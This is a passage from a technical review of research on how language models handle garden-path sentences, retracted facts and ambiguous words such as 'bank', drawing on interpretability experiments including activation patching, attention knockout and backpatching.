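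The results of removing the old features support this, with one exception. Removing the ten features that most favoured the garden-path reading of the deer type raised accuracy on that type only from 70.9% to 72.9%. Features from the hired-chef type had larger effects on the same questions. Removing those that favoured the garden path raised accuracy to 79.2%, and removing those that favoured the correct reading lowered it to 60.4%. Accuracy should move in these directions if reading-specific features do affect the answers, but there were only two questions for each of 24 sentences, so the changes amount to just four or five answers.

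Generic "yes" and "no" features also cannot explain how Gemma got most of the answers right. Gemma must have used information about which answer suited which sentence. That information may be spread over many features whose effects are too small to pass the threshold.

### How much of the mechanism the features cover

Researchers use a measure called faithfulness to check how much of a model's behaviour a selected set of features reproduces. Let m be the model's preference for the garden-path word over the other one, before it turns its scores into probabilities. Then:

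faithfulness = average of [m(selected features) − m(no features)] / [m(whole model) − m(no features)]

A value of 1 means that the selected features shift the preference as far as the whole model does. Pythia's value was 0.20 on the lights type, so the features accounted for a fifth of the shift. Its value of 3.48 on the deer type is no better, because the selected features shifted the preference about three and a half times as far as the whole model did. The list must therefore leave out many features that push the other way. Gemma's values were 0.07 and 0.23.

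Getting close to 1 would take many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. The switching experiments still show directly that some of the labelled features matter, but the low values weaken the result about questions. The two lists have almost no overlap, but both are very incomplete, so many shared features could be missing from them. Hanna and Mueller accept that Gemma may have a reanalysis mechanism that they did not find.

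Sparse autoencoders are also limited because they describe each token's state separately. *Priors in Time* (2025) examined features in 50 garden-path sentences like "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. The similarity between the verb's autoencoder features and its neighbours' changed sharply between garden-path and control sentences. The similarity hardly changed in one component of a rival method, which takes earlier tokens into account. Some of what a model computes about sentence structure may therefore lie in the relations between tokens' states, which a list of active features misses.

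### Why models are less surprised than people

Surprisal is another test for early commitment. A model that had completely ruled out the right reading would give the disambiguating word almost no probability, so its surprisal would rise by far more than the 4 bits or so that GPT-2 shows at "was" in "The girl fed the lamb was upset". If "was" is impossible on the wrong reading and as likely on the right one as in an unambiguous control sentence, this rise means that GPT-2 still gave the right reading a probability of about 1/16.

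Surprisal would have to rise by about 150 bits to account for the human slowdown in such sentences, which would make the word some 10^45 times less likely. Huang and colleagues found that the models' surprisal also fails to reproduce the order of difficulty. On the word after the disambiguating one, people slowed down by 202 milliseconds in the "fed the lamb" type, 150 in the deer type and 64 in the lights type. Huang and colleagues concluded that predicting the next word is probably not enough to explain how people process syntax. Alternatively, people may predict the next word, but with different probabilities from the models'.

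People's probabilities may differ from a model's because people keep fewer structures in play, so Timkey and colleagues limited the number in their models. These models compute the next word's probability under each structure they have kept, then average the results, weighted by how likely each structure is. The garden-path effect was largest when the models kept between two and ten structures. It was smallest when they kept only one, because that structure was often so poor that the control sentence became surprising too. In ordinary sentences, however, surprisal matched human reading times better when the models kept more structures. If people had a fixed limit, imposing it on the models should have improved the predictions for both kinds of sentence.

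Surprisal at the disambiguating word stayed far too low even when only the wrong reading was left, although the word is ungrammatical under that reading. So these models give some probability to continuations that their own analysis of the sentence rules out. This weakens the argument from GPT-2's 4 bits, since low surprisal may come from that probability as well as from a second reading. The figure of 1/16 is then an upper limit, and the features in Pythia are better evidence that both readings are present.

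### A model that matches human readers

Yoshida and colleagues trained GPT-2 on human reading times, using a penalty to keep the number of milliseconds predicted per bit of surprisal close to its original value. Without the penalty, training could have lowered surprisal elsewhere in the sentence so that each bit predicted more reading time.

The table shows results for the smallest GPT-2 at the word after the disambiguating one, on sentences held out of training. The times come from Huang and colleagues. The shares come from Yoshida and colleagues, who left out responses slower than three seconds.

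| Sentence | Human slowdown | Share predicted before training | Share predicted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained calm | 202 ms | 7% | 73% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | 150 ms | 15% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained calm | 64 ms | 19% | 83% |

The trained model also ranked the three types as people do. Training on one type helped with the others. After training on only the "fed" type, the model predicted a 51.5-millisecond slowdown for the "found" type, up from 9.6, so it probably hadn't just memorised which words follow which verbs. Training mostly raised surprisal and made GPT-2 worse at predicting ordinary text, though its score on a grammar test fell only from 82% to 80%.

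Yoshida and colleagues also tried this method on a difficulty that researchers usually attribute to memory, because the method's success would mean little if it could fit any pattern. People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator". The best model captured only 22% of this difference, and in most cases training made its predictions for ordinary reading worse, which suggests that the method can't fit every pattern.

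### Reading on and looking back

Huang and Yoshida both used reading times from people who saw one word at a time and could not look back. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 368 people reading whole sentences and compared them with 409 sets of surprisal estimates. Eye tracking separates the times when readers moved on from the times when they went back.

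When readers moved on, the disambiguating word slowed them by 17 milliseconds, and GPT-2 predicted 12. Surprisal badly underestimated how often readers looked back and how much longer they took when they did. They looked back 92% more often than in the control sentences, but no model predicted an increase of more than 8%. When they looked back, they took an extra 313 milliseconds to get past the word, and the highest prediction was 29. Larger and better-trained models made less accurate predictions.

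Changing how surprisal converts into reading time would not help. Timkey and colleagues compared words to which GPT-2 gave the same surprisal, between 12 and 15 bits. When readers looked back from the following word, they took 802 milliseconds to get past it in ordinary sentences and 1,840 milliseconds in garden-path sentences. No rule that simply assigns longer times to higher surprisal can produce both figures.

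This is the strongest evidence so far that people sometimes do something extra, which Timkey and colleagues suggest is reanalysis. They did not test a model trained in Yoshida's way, but if such a model's surprisals were high enough to explain the rereading, they would probably predict too much delay when readers move on without rereading.

Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, kept the idea that readers update probabilities but changed what the probabilities are about. The structures in Levy's derivation include the words themselves, which is why the total change comes out equal to surprisal. Zhou and colleagues removed the words and measured only the change in sentence structure. With p as the probability of a structure T before the new word and q as its probability after, their measure is:

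D_α = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ q(T) × (q(T)/p(T))^(α−1)

As α approaches 1, this measure becomes the relative entropy that Levy used. Higher values of α give more weight to changes among the most probable structures. The last word causes much the same structural change in "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table", although "table" is far more surprising than "cat".

This was the only measure of those Zhou and colleagues compared that ranked the three garden-path types as people do. It did best at high values of α, which fits the idea that people drop unlikely readings altogether. But it still underestimated the slowdown and was no better than the other measures at predicting which sentences within a type were hardest.

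### From two readings to a revision

Parallel readings make revision easier in one respect. If a model already has the subject reading of "the deer" available when it reaches "ran", it only has to give that reading more weight, whereas a model without that reading must build it from scratch.

In a transformer, the states for "the deer" hold both the wrong reading and the right one, and "ran" cannot change them. In Levy's mathematical model, a reading disappears once it is ruled out, but later tokens in a transformer can still use it, and it may be the stronger of the two.

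A model that holds two readings at once may therefore revise its first reading completely or not at all. Hanna and Mueller's features show which readings were available before the disambiguating word, but Gemma's wrong answers show that a model can have the right reading available and still answer wrongly. Activation patching, which Ding used on larger models, can test whether the old reading causes a later output.

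## What an abandoned reading does to later text

In *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences*, Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues (2006) measured how often people reuse a sentence structure they have just abandoned. Participants read sentences like "While the man was visiting the children played outside", in which readers first take "the children" as the object of "visiting". They then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed", where adding "the baby" would repeat the abandoned structure by giving the verb an object. In the first of three experiments, 33.6% of completions contained an object after a garden-path sentence, compared with 29.1% after the same sentence with a comma that prevented the misreading. Van Gompel and colleagues concluded that the old reading stays active, either because it leaves a trace in memory or because readers don't finish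 reanalysing the sentence.

Ding adapted this experiment for 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. Garden paths help separate two explanations of why people repeat structures. One is that a structure stays active for a while after someone processes it, which makes it easier to reuse. The other is that people learn from their errors, so a surprising sentence changes what they expect next. Both predict repetition after an ordinary sentence. After a garden path, however, lingering activation should make another object more likely, while learning from the error should make it less likely.

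### Separating the old reading from commas and verbs

Each test pairs a complete sentence, called the prime, with an unfinished sentence that shares no content words with it. Ding wrote several versions of each prime.

| Label | Prime | Role of "the deer" |
|---|---|---|
| GP | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | First looks like an object, then turns out to be a subject |
| CUE | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods | Subject, because of the comma |
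| NB | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods | Subject, because "slept" takes no object |
| NC | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods | Subject, for both reasons |
| TB | While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods | Really is the object |

After each prime, Ding measured how strongly the model favoured giving the next verb an object:

L = log P(While the nurse washed the baby,) − log P(While the nurse washed, the baby)

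The two strings differ only in where the comma falls. A higher L means the model favors the reading in which the nurse washes the baby.

The human experiment compared garden-path sentences with comma versions, but that comparison is risky for a model. A model that has just processed a sentence with a missing comma may leave out the next comma too, which would raise L even if no object reading lingered. Comparing GP with NB keeps the punctuation the same but changes the verb, and "hunted" might raise L simply because it often takes an object. Ding therefore combined four versions:

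A = (GP − NB) − (CUE − NC)

Each label stands for the average L after that kind of prime. To illustrate the subtraction with invented numbers, suppose L is 1.0 after NC, a missing comma adds 0.4, a verb that can take an object adds 0.3, and a lingering object reading adds 0.7.

| Invented values of L | With comma | Without comma |
|---|---|---|
| "slept" | 1.0 (NC) | 1.4 (NB) |
| "hunted" | 1.3 (CUE) | 2.4 (GP) |

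GP minus CUE is 1.1, but 0.4 of that comes from the comma. GP minus NB is 1.0, but 0.3 of that comes from the verb. The full contrast removes both effects and leaves (2.4 − 1.4) − (1.3 − 1.0) = 0.7, the part that comes from the old reading. Ding calls this the residue.

### How large the residue is

Twenty-two of the models took part in the main experiment, which used 93 garden-path sentences. The residue was positive in all of them, although for Pythia-160M the uncertainty was too large to rule out zero. It averaged 0.72 nats. (A nat is the unit of surprisal and log-odds when the logarithm is natural, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

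Adding 0.72 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds. This would raise the probability of the version with the deer as the object from 50% to 67%, or from 10% to 19%. A prime in which the deer really was the object had an effect of about 0.95 nats, so a reading that the input had ruled out was still 76% as effective as a correct one.

The size of the residue depends on the sentences. On 48 families of sentences that Ding had set aside until the analysis was final, it was again positive in all 22 models, but the median was only 0.36 nats. On the items that Christianson and colleagues wrote for human readers, it was positive in all 24 models, with a median of 1.05 nats. Larger models don't reliably have a smaller residue. In the main experiment, it was 0.16 nats in the smallest GPT-2, 1.16 in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 0.52 in Llama-3.1-70B.

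L only compares two fixed strings, so Ding also had 12 models each write completions for about 57,000 prompts. The residue raised the share of completions with an object by 5 percentage points on average. The effect was positive in 11 models under the planned scoring rules and in all 12 under a refined version. An effect of that size is easy to detect over thousands of completions but would change few of them.

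A model's answers to comprehension questions don't reliably show how large the residue is. Ding asked questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?" and compared the wrong answers with the residue for each sentence. The correlation ranged from −0.30 to 0.15 in the ten models that passed the control questions. Both measures gave consistent results when Ding split the data in half, so noise can't easily explain the weak correlation. A model that answers correctly may therefore still be reusing the old structure.

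### Comma habits and overlapping words

The contrast removes the effects of commas and verbs only if those effects are additive. A model might instead infer from the prime that the writer omits commas specifically after verbs like "hunted", and the contrast would not remove the effect of that inference.

To test this, Ding used the prime "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", which has the same verb and the same missing comma, but "they" cannot be an object. A comma habit alone should have made this prime work as well as the garden path, but the garden path's effect was larger by 0.47 nats on average, again after subtracting the results for verbs like "slept". About two thirds of the residue therefore depends on a noun phrase that could have been an object. Ding attributes the rest to the object that the model expects after "hunted", though a comma habit could account for some of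 it.

Another possibility is that the words "hunted the deer" have an effect whatever the sentence around them. "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods" contains the same three words, but the deer cannot be the object. The median effect of this prime was only 12% of the residue, but the effect was much larger in some strong models, at 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and more than half in two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. In those models, a good part of what looks like an abandoned reading may come from a local reading that the grammar never allowed.

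Ding also tried 64 sentences like "The student forgot the solution was in the back of the book", where "the solution" first looks like the object of "forgot". The residue was positive in 19 of 22 models but averaged only 0.03 nats, which changes the odds by 3%. Real objects in these primes also had little effect, at 0.03 to 0.20 nats, probably because the unfinished sentences still had the structure of the deer sentence. The experiment suggests that the residue is not unique to one construction, but gives little evidence of its strength in others.

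### An adjustment towards the correct structure

Reading a garden-path sentence can also make its correct structure less surprising to the model in later sentences. Ding, who calls this effect adaptation, found it by measuring the surprisal of "cried" in "While the nurse washed the baby cried". A lingering object reading should make "cried" more surprising, because the model would take "the baby" as the object of "washed", whereas adaptation should make it less surprising.

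The two effects almost cancelled on average, leaving a residue of only 0.05 nats on this measure. The residue was reliably positive in five models and reliably negative in four. To separate the two effects, Ding compared individual sentences. In all 22 models, the residue was larger when the model had more strongly expected an object after "hunted". The residue on "cried" was smaller in 21 of the 22 when "ran" had been more surprising. The effects depend on different properties of the prime, as the two explanations of human priming predict.

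This comparison doesn't prove that the surprise caused the adaptation, because the sentences also differ in many other ways. Ding therefore kept each prime the same up to "the deer" and changed only what came next. This left the initial object reading intact but made the disambiguating word more or less surprising. More surprising words reduced the residue in the three models where the earlier comparison had suggested they would, and had almost no effect in the other two.

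Adaptation also appears in the text that models write, where it can hide the residue of the abandoned reading. When Ding compared garden-path primes with comma primes, as in the human experiment, seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models produced significantly fewer objects after the garden path. The drop was 17.6 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B. This happened because up to 29% of a model's completions after a garden path were themselves garden-path sentences without a comma, compared with at most 2.4% after a comma prime. With those completions excluded, all 12 models produced more objects after the garden path, by a median of 10 points. People completed the fragments aloud, so they could not copy a missing comma.

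### Which words carry the old reading

Ding used activation patching in nine models to find out whether the old reading reaches later text through the states for "the deer" or through those for "ran into the woods". He replaced the states for "the deer" at every layer with those from the comma version, then recomputed the states for the later clause. In the first test, the model continued with "While the nurse washed", using the copied states for "the deer" and the original states for everything else. In the second, it used the recomputed states for "ran into the woods" and the original states for "the deer". The figures below are the results minus those from the same replacements in the "slept" sentences.

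Replacing the states for "the deer" left 37% of the residue on average, while replacing those for the later clause left 101%. The table shows how much these figures varied between models.

| Model | Residue left after replacing "the deer" | Residue left after replacing "ran into the woods" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 65% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28% | 103% |
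| Qwen3-8B-Base | 71% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 134% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | 194% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 189% |

In the two largest models, almost all of the residue came from the states for "the deer". The estimates are imprecise, but the upper limits on the share from other sources are only 21% and 22%. Replacing the later clause nearly doubled the residue in these models, probably because the original clause carried the adaptation, which had been reducing the residue.

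The surprisal of "cried" supports this explanation. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the noun phrase lowered the residue on that measure by 0.79 nats, and replacing the clause raised it by 1.46. The average was near zero because these two large effects went in opposite directions. Slattery and colleagues attributed human misreadings to competition between an old structure and a new one, and in these models the two structures seem to be represented in different words of the sentence.

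Replacing a state might weaken the residue just by disrupting the model. To check, Ding copied the states for "the deer" from another run in which the deer also looked like an object, but with the sentence "It was a quiet morning" in front. This left 70% to 111% of the residue in place, so most of the drop in the main test came from the change of reading. Replacing states only in the upper half of the network made no difference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Mistral-7B, so later text picks up the old reading from the lower and middle layers.

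Ding also tried to isolate the part of the state that marks the deer as an object. A probe distinguished objects from subjects with 96% to 99% accuracy, but shifting the states along the probe's learned direction reduced the residue more than random shifts did in only three of seven models. The old reading is probably spread across many parts of the state, and the probe, though highly accurate, did not capture the part that mattered most.

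### Where the predictions failed

Ding recorded predictions for each confirmatory experiment before collecting its data, and several of those predictions failed. On the sentences set aside for later testing, a stronger expectation of an object went with a larger residue on "cried" in only 6 of 15 models, and the predicted effect of surprise appeared in 9. Neither relation held for sentences of the "forgot the solution" type. For sentences like the one about the hired chef, surprise had the predicted effect in 6 of 9 models, but the expectation of an object had none.

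An attempt to strengthen the old reading with ordinary text also failed. Ding put a sentence such as "The man had been tracking the deer since dawn" before the garden path, which should have made the model expect "the deer" as an object. The test counted only if this happened in more than 70% of the sentence families, and no model got above 64%. The causal evidence that the stored reading produces the residue therefore comes only from editing internal states.

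Ding chose the formula for A after seeing results from the first two models, so the sentences set aside are a better test of it than the original 93. All the models were open and had at most 70 billion parameters, and the detailed results cover one type of English sentence.

### Facts that a later sentence corrects

Unlike a garden-path sentence, an explicit correction doesn't leave the reader to work out that the first reading was wrong. Ding tested 200 short texts built from ten templates, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The texts ended with "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding compared the probabilities of the two days. In the control texts, the first sentence gave Thursday as the day of the dinner, so "Thursday" appeared just as often but had nothing to do with the meeting.

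Compared with the control, the old value gained 0.6 to 2.3 nats in eight of nine models, which multiplies its odds against the new value by between about 2 and 10. The models could still have favored the new day. If it were 50 times as likely as the old day in the control, a shift of 2.3 nats would leave it five times as likely. Ding's conclusion that the eight models "still prefer" the old value therefore goes further than this measure supports. The ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, shifted 2.2 nats away from the old value. Instruction training alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was among the eight.

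Ding then used attention knockout to trace how the old value reached the answer. In six models, it travelled through the words between the original statement and the answer. Blocking the answer's attention to the original statement left the old value's pull on the answer intact, but blocking those words' attention to the statement removed it. The correction itself was among the words that passed on the old value. In Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the answer drew on the original statement directly, and blocking that route removed at least half of the pull. Llama-3.1-70B seems to have used both routes, since blocking the intervening words' attention to the statement also removed the pull.

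Ding expected the pull to weaken if he changed the states of the old statement. He replaced them with states from a text that had labelled the statement a mistake in advance, but between 72% and 113% of the pull remained. A corrected fact therefore doesn't persist in quite the same way as the old reading of a garden-path sentence.

The same persistence appears with many more updates. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly changed the value of a variable and asked Qwen2.5-7B for the current one. Of its 333 errors, 331 were earlier values of the same variable. In a related test with dialogues about people's preferences, a probe still gave the current value a probability of about 85% when the model had answered with an old one. The model had evidently not lost the new value, but the share of its attention going to old values was 19 percentage points higher when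 it answered wrongly.

Newer models can handle far more updates, but there is still a limit. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models lists in which 46 categories each received up to 300 values in turn. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. Every model recalled the first value better than the latest, although the gap was small for Claude 4.5 Opus. Guo and colleagues also tested two models on logs of 2,048 operations. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 18 of 40. Because these logs require long chains of bookkeeping, the models may have lost track of an item rather than failed to drop an old fact.

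### Adding a correction or removing the error

A chat program normally sends the model the entire conversation with every new message, so when a user corrects a mistake, the model still receives the mistake before the correction. Ding concludes that adding a correction is less effective than deleting the mistake. This follows from the mechanism, because deleted text leaves no states for the model to use when it processes later words, but Ding didn't compare the two methods.

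Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, studied models that store conclusions and consult them later. After replacing a wrong fact with the right one, they either kept or removed a conclusion that the model had drawn from the wrong fact. Accuracy over 462 questions was 90.7% with the old conclusion still in memory and 99.6% without it. Replacing the old conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the errors came from its content rather than the extra text. Correcting a wrong fact is therefore not always enough, because the model may already have drawn conclusions from it. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for two Qwen models. Replacing an unrelated statement with an outdated one lowered accuracy, and every answer that became wrong as a result gave the outdated value.

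Removing earlier text helps less when the added text is good enough. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a system in which a separate model restates everything the user has asked for and lists the assistant's mistakes. The researchers either appended this analysis to the conversation or replaced the conversation with it. In single runs on one set of difficult tasks, replacement raised accuracy from 53% to 58% for code and from 32% to 48% for database queries, but lowered it from 80% to 75% for mathematics. On a larger set with three other models, replacement beat appending by at most 1.4 percentage points, and both methods beat the unedited conversation by at least 13 points.

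Guo and colleagues found that a reminder of the current value, placed just before the question, raised accuracy from 16% to 99% in Qwen2.5-3B but only from 42% to 65% in Llama-3.1-8B. Telling a model to forget is less effective. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) inserted instructions to disregard all earlier values of a category, which improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points after 100 updates. Many of the remaining errors were values that appeared just before the instruction. If a correction has to be appended, restating the current facts in full near the question seems better than saying that the earlier ones no longer apply.

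An appended retraction can also make a model abandon a conclusion that still holds. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if none had it, the one with the highest score. They then withdrew the priority. When the chosen candidate also had the highest score, the right answer stayed the same, but accuracy fell from 100% to 46.7%. When the answer had to change, accuracy was 93.1%. Brief reasoning raised accuracy on the unchanged answers to 74.5%. The models often treated the loss of one reason as a rejection of the conclusion, so a changed answer after a correction is not enough to show that a model has revised its reading properly.

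Removing text can also do harm, because the model may still need something in it. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tested models on solving customers' phone problems by looking up information with software tools. With the full conversation, three models succeeded in 68% to 79% of cases. When the researchers deleted all of the assistant's earlier messages, which held the lookup results, the models repeated the lookups until they ran out of steps and solved no cases. In *Mutable Transcripts*, Barry and Hines (2026) propose a narrower kind of removal, in which the user describes a correction and a model rewrites the affected parts of the conversation. The 17 people who tried their prototype preferred it to ordinary chat and felt more confident that the model would follow the correction, but their ratings don't show whether it did.

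## The word "bank": a sense settled too late for the answer

In a garden-path sentence, the evidence for the right reading comes after the ambiguous words. Models can also go wrong when the evidence comes first, in which case there is no first reading to revise. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe a conversation with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash about a man who takes the day off work, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When the user asked about footwear, the model advised against sandals at a river bank. The user then asked whether the man would find an ATM there, and the model replied that he very likely would, because most banks have them, "especially those located near bodies of water popular for fishing".

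Mozer and colleagues note that the model sometimes got this right and that newer, more powerful models are much less prone to the error. The example is also imperfect, since a question about an ATM hints that the user means a financial bank. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) studied the same kind of error under controlled conditions and proposed an explanation.

### Too early in the sentence or too early in the layers

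Causal attention keeps "ran" out of the model's states for "the deer" at every layer, so more layers would not help. But in "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank. Is it a financial institution?", the state for "bank" can draw on "fishing rod", though the model may need several layers to work out what the rod implies about the bank. The right sense may then exist only in the upper layers, where the lower layers of later tokens cannot use it.

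Suppose the state for "bank" settles on the river sense at layer 15 (the layer numbers here are invented). At layer 12, a question token draws on states from layer 11, where "bank" still mixes the two senses or favours the wrong one. The token could draw on "bank" again at layer 16, but this doesn't help if the model has already gathered the information for its answer.

Engineers call this kind of fault a race condition. Two processes run side by side, and the result is right only if they finish in a certain order. In the model, one process brings the clue into the state for "bank" while another brings "bank" into the states of the question tokens. Nothing ensures that the word's sense is settled before the question tokens take it in. Lepori and colleagues therefore predicted a critical window of layers in which the question tokens take in the ambiguous word, after which further changes to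 that word no longer affect the answer. They also predicted that the model would fail mainly when the word's sense is still unsettled as the window closes.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) examines how the clue reaches the ambiguous word. Each layer has several attention heads, units that distribute attention in different ways. In phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", one head in the smallest Pythia model (14 million parameters) gave an average of 76% of its attention to the word that settles the sense. Disabling such heads made the model worse at telling senses apart. The small model's heads depended heavily on the clue's position and part of speech, while a model with 410 million parameters had several heads that still worked when these changed. In a weak model, a clue a few words away may therefore not reach the ambiguous word at all.

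### Questions among irrelevant sentences

Lepori and colleagues wrote three sets of questions, mainly for Gemma-2-9b, an open Google model. The first set has 20 ambiguous words, each with two possible clues, such as a fishing rod or a deposit for "bank". Questions in the second set state that a country has renamed its capital, for example from Cairo to Beirut, and ask for the capital's name. Questions in the third set contradict or confirm a stereotype by stating that a soldier or a chief executive is somebody's grandmother or grandfather, then ask whether that person is a man or a woman.

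Each item has two questions, one with the correct answer yes and the other no, and the model scores only if it gets both right. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and always answering yes would score zero. To make the task harder, the researchers inserted up to five irrelevant Wikipedia sentences before or after the clue.

Gemma was nearly perfect without these distractors and much less accurate with them in all three sets. For the later experiments, Lepori and colleagues looked for conditions with accuracy near 50%, so that it could rise or fall. Gemma scored 50.0% on the ambiguous-word pairs with three distractors and 49.0% on the renamed capitals with one. On the gender questions, it still scored 85.0% in the condition they used.

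Ding tried and failed to strengthen an abandoned reading by adding ordinary text. Here, a few irrelevant sentences were enough to make a model miss a clue, so anyone who writes the input can trigger the effect. But an attacker gains nothing from a wrong answer about a river bank, and a model would refuse none of these questions.

### Evidence for a critical window

Three measurements suggest that Gemma's window closes near layer 20, about halfway up the model. Lepori and colleagues first added up the attention from later tokens to the ambiguous word, the country or the profession. It was highest in the middle layers, which fits the idea that the question tokens collect their information there, but attention alone doesn't prove that the model used that information.

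They then applied the logit lens to the last token of the question and measured how far "yes" led "no". The lead looked the same for questions the model answered correctly and those it got wrong until the middle layers, and the two groups had separated by about layer 20. The leading word became a reliable guide to the answer only in the last several layers. Before that, only the size of the lead carried information, because "no" tended to lead in the lower half of the model and "yes" in the upper half, whatever the right answer was.

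The causal test was an attention knockout applied to five layers at a time. In roughly the first half of the layers, blocking attention to the clue lowered accuracy, and blocking attention to the distractors raised it. Neither had any effect in later layers. This is the best of the three pieces of evidence, but it is only indirect evidence about the window. The test blocked attention to the clue and the distractors, not to "bank" itself, so it shows when the surrounding text stops mattering rather than when the question tokens stop using the word.

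The attention and distractor results also held in Llama-2-13b. In Gemma-2-2b, which has 26 layers, the window closed near layer 10, again close to the middle. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the window grows with the number of layers, which might partly explain why deeper models use context better. Their figures give this little support, because the smaller and larger Gemma models scored 49.2% and 50.0% on the same condition.

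### When the sense emerges, and what happens if it comes earlier

To see when a word's sense emerged, the researchers used Patchscopes to describe the word's meaning at different layers, and had another language model judge the descriptions. For "bow" in the sense of a ribbon, the description was a bow and arrow at layers 0 and 6 and a decorative knot at layer 8. For "spring" as a source of water, it was first a software package, then the season, then water. Distractors delayed the right sense. When the model answered wrongly, the right sense was less likely to have appeared at any layer, so some failures probably occurred because the clue never affected the model's reading of the word, rather than affecting it too late.

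If timing does matter, supplying the right sense sooner should repair some answers. Lepori and colleagues tried this in several ways:

- They copied the word's state from a run without distractors into the same layer of a run with them.
- They took the word's state from a later layer and put it into an earlier layer of the same text, a technique called backpatching.
- They repeated the backpatching but held the copied state fixed through all the layers in between, so that the model could not process it any further.

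All three raised accuracy on all three sets of questions. Backpatching raised it by more than 30 percentage points on the ambiguous words. The fixed version did about as well, which suggests that the benefit came from having the sense earlier rather than from extra processing. (The exception was copying into layers 2 and 4, where the fixed version did worse.)

The 30-point gain is an upper limit that no one could reach in practice, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers for each pair of questions and counted the pair as solved if any combination worked. No single combination came close to 30 points, and copying into the earliest layers often made results worse. To check whether the gain came from lucky hits, they added random noise to the word's state, making about 20 attempts at each of a series of layers. Accuracy rose only slightly, but the noise was 1% or 5% of the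 size of the original values, which disturbs the state much less than copying in a state from another layer. Copying in a late state from an unrelated word would have been a stricter test.

Backpatching comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which reports a similar problem in two-step questions. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must first identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. In up to 66% of selected cases where a model could produce both facts separately but failed to combine them, some backpatch produced the right answer, again after a search over layers. In four of six models, the first step also emerged at a later layer, on average, in failures than in successes. The same difficulty in another task makes the timing explanation more plausible.

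### Sending late results back down

Lepori and colleagues say their repairs are not yet practical, because one must know beforehand which word to patch and which layers to use. They propose adding recurrent connections, which would let the upper-layer states of earlier tokens influence the lower layers of later ones. A question token could then use the settled sense of "bank" from its first layers on.

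Mozer and colleagues argue that models already have one such route, which is writing out their reasoning. When a model writes "this is a river bank", a result from its top layer becomes a token that every layer can use from then on. They call this a "cop out" for ordinary language, since people settle the sense of a word without talking themselves through it. This objection is about efficiency and gives no reason to expect that written reasoning would fail to correct the error.

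Later work has built the missing route into existing models. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, describe a method called Recirculation, which adds a rescaled copy of a deep state to a shallower one. The deep state contains what the shallow one already holds as well as what the layers in between have added, so they argue that such copies become increasingly redundant as a model gets more of these connections. They feed back only the difference:

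Δ = state at the deeper layer − state at the shallower layer

On ordinary web text, Gemma3-4B had a perplexity (2 to the power of its average surprisal in bits) of 23.7. Feeding back the whole state lowered this to 22.8, and feeding back only the difference lowered it to 21.9. A version that learns which layers to connect raised average accuracy on reasoning tests by 2.1 to 2.3 points, and by 4.7 points on questions that take several steps. These gains are much smaller than the 30 points from backpatching, but backpatching's gain depends on choosing the best layers for each question after seeing the answer. The feedback results come from general reasoning tests, so we don't yet know whether feedback fixes the "bank" error.

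### Senses that separate and draw together again

A word's sense can also become harder to see in the upper layers while it still affects what the model predicts. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared a model's states for the same word in two sentences that use it in different senses. They measured the difference by cosine distance:

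distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is 0 when two states point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. The table gives the typical distance for words like "bank" that have unrelated meanings.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (12 layers) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

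In all three models, the two states differed most in the middle layers and then became somewhat more similar again, while the logit lens's next-word predictions for them kept diverging up to the last layers. When the researchers swapped the two states in a late layer, about 95% of the ten most likely next words matched those of the other sentence. A high figure is expected so close to the output, because the model computes the next word from that state. Still, it confirms that two states can be fairly similar by this measure and lead to very different predictions.

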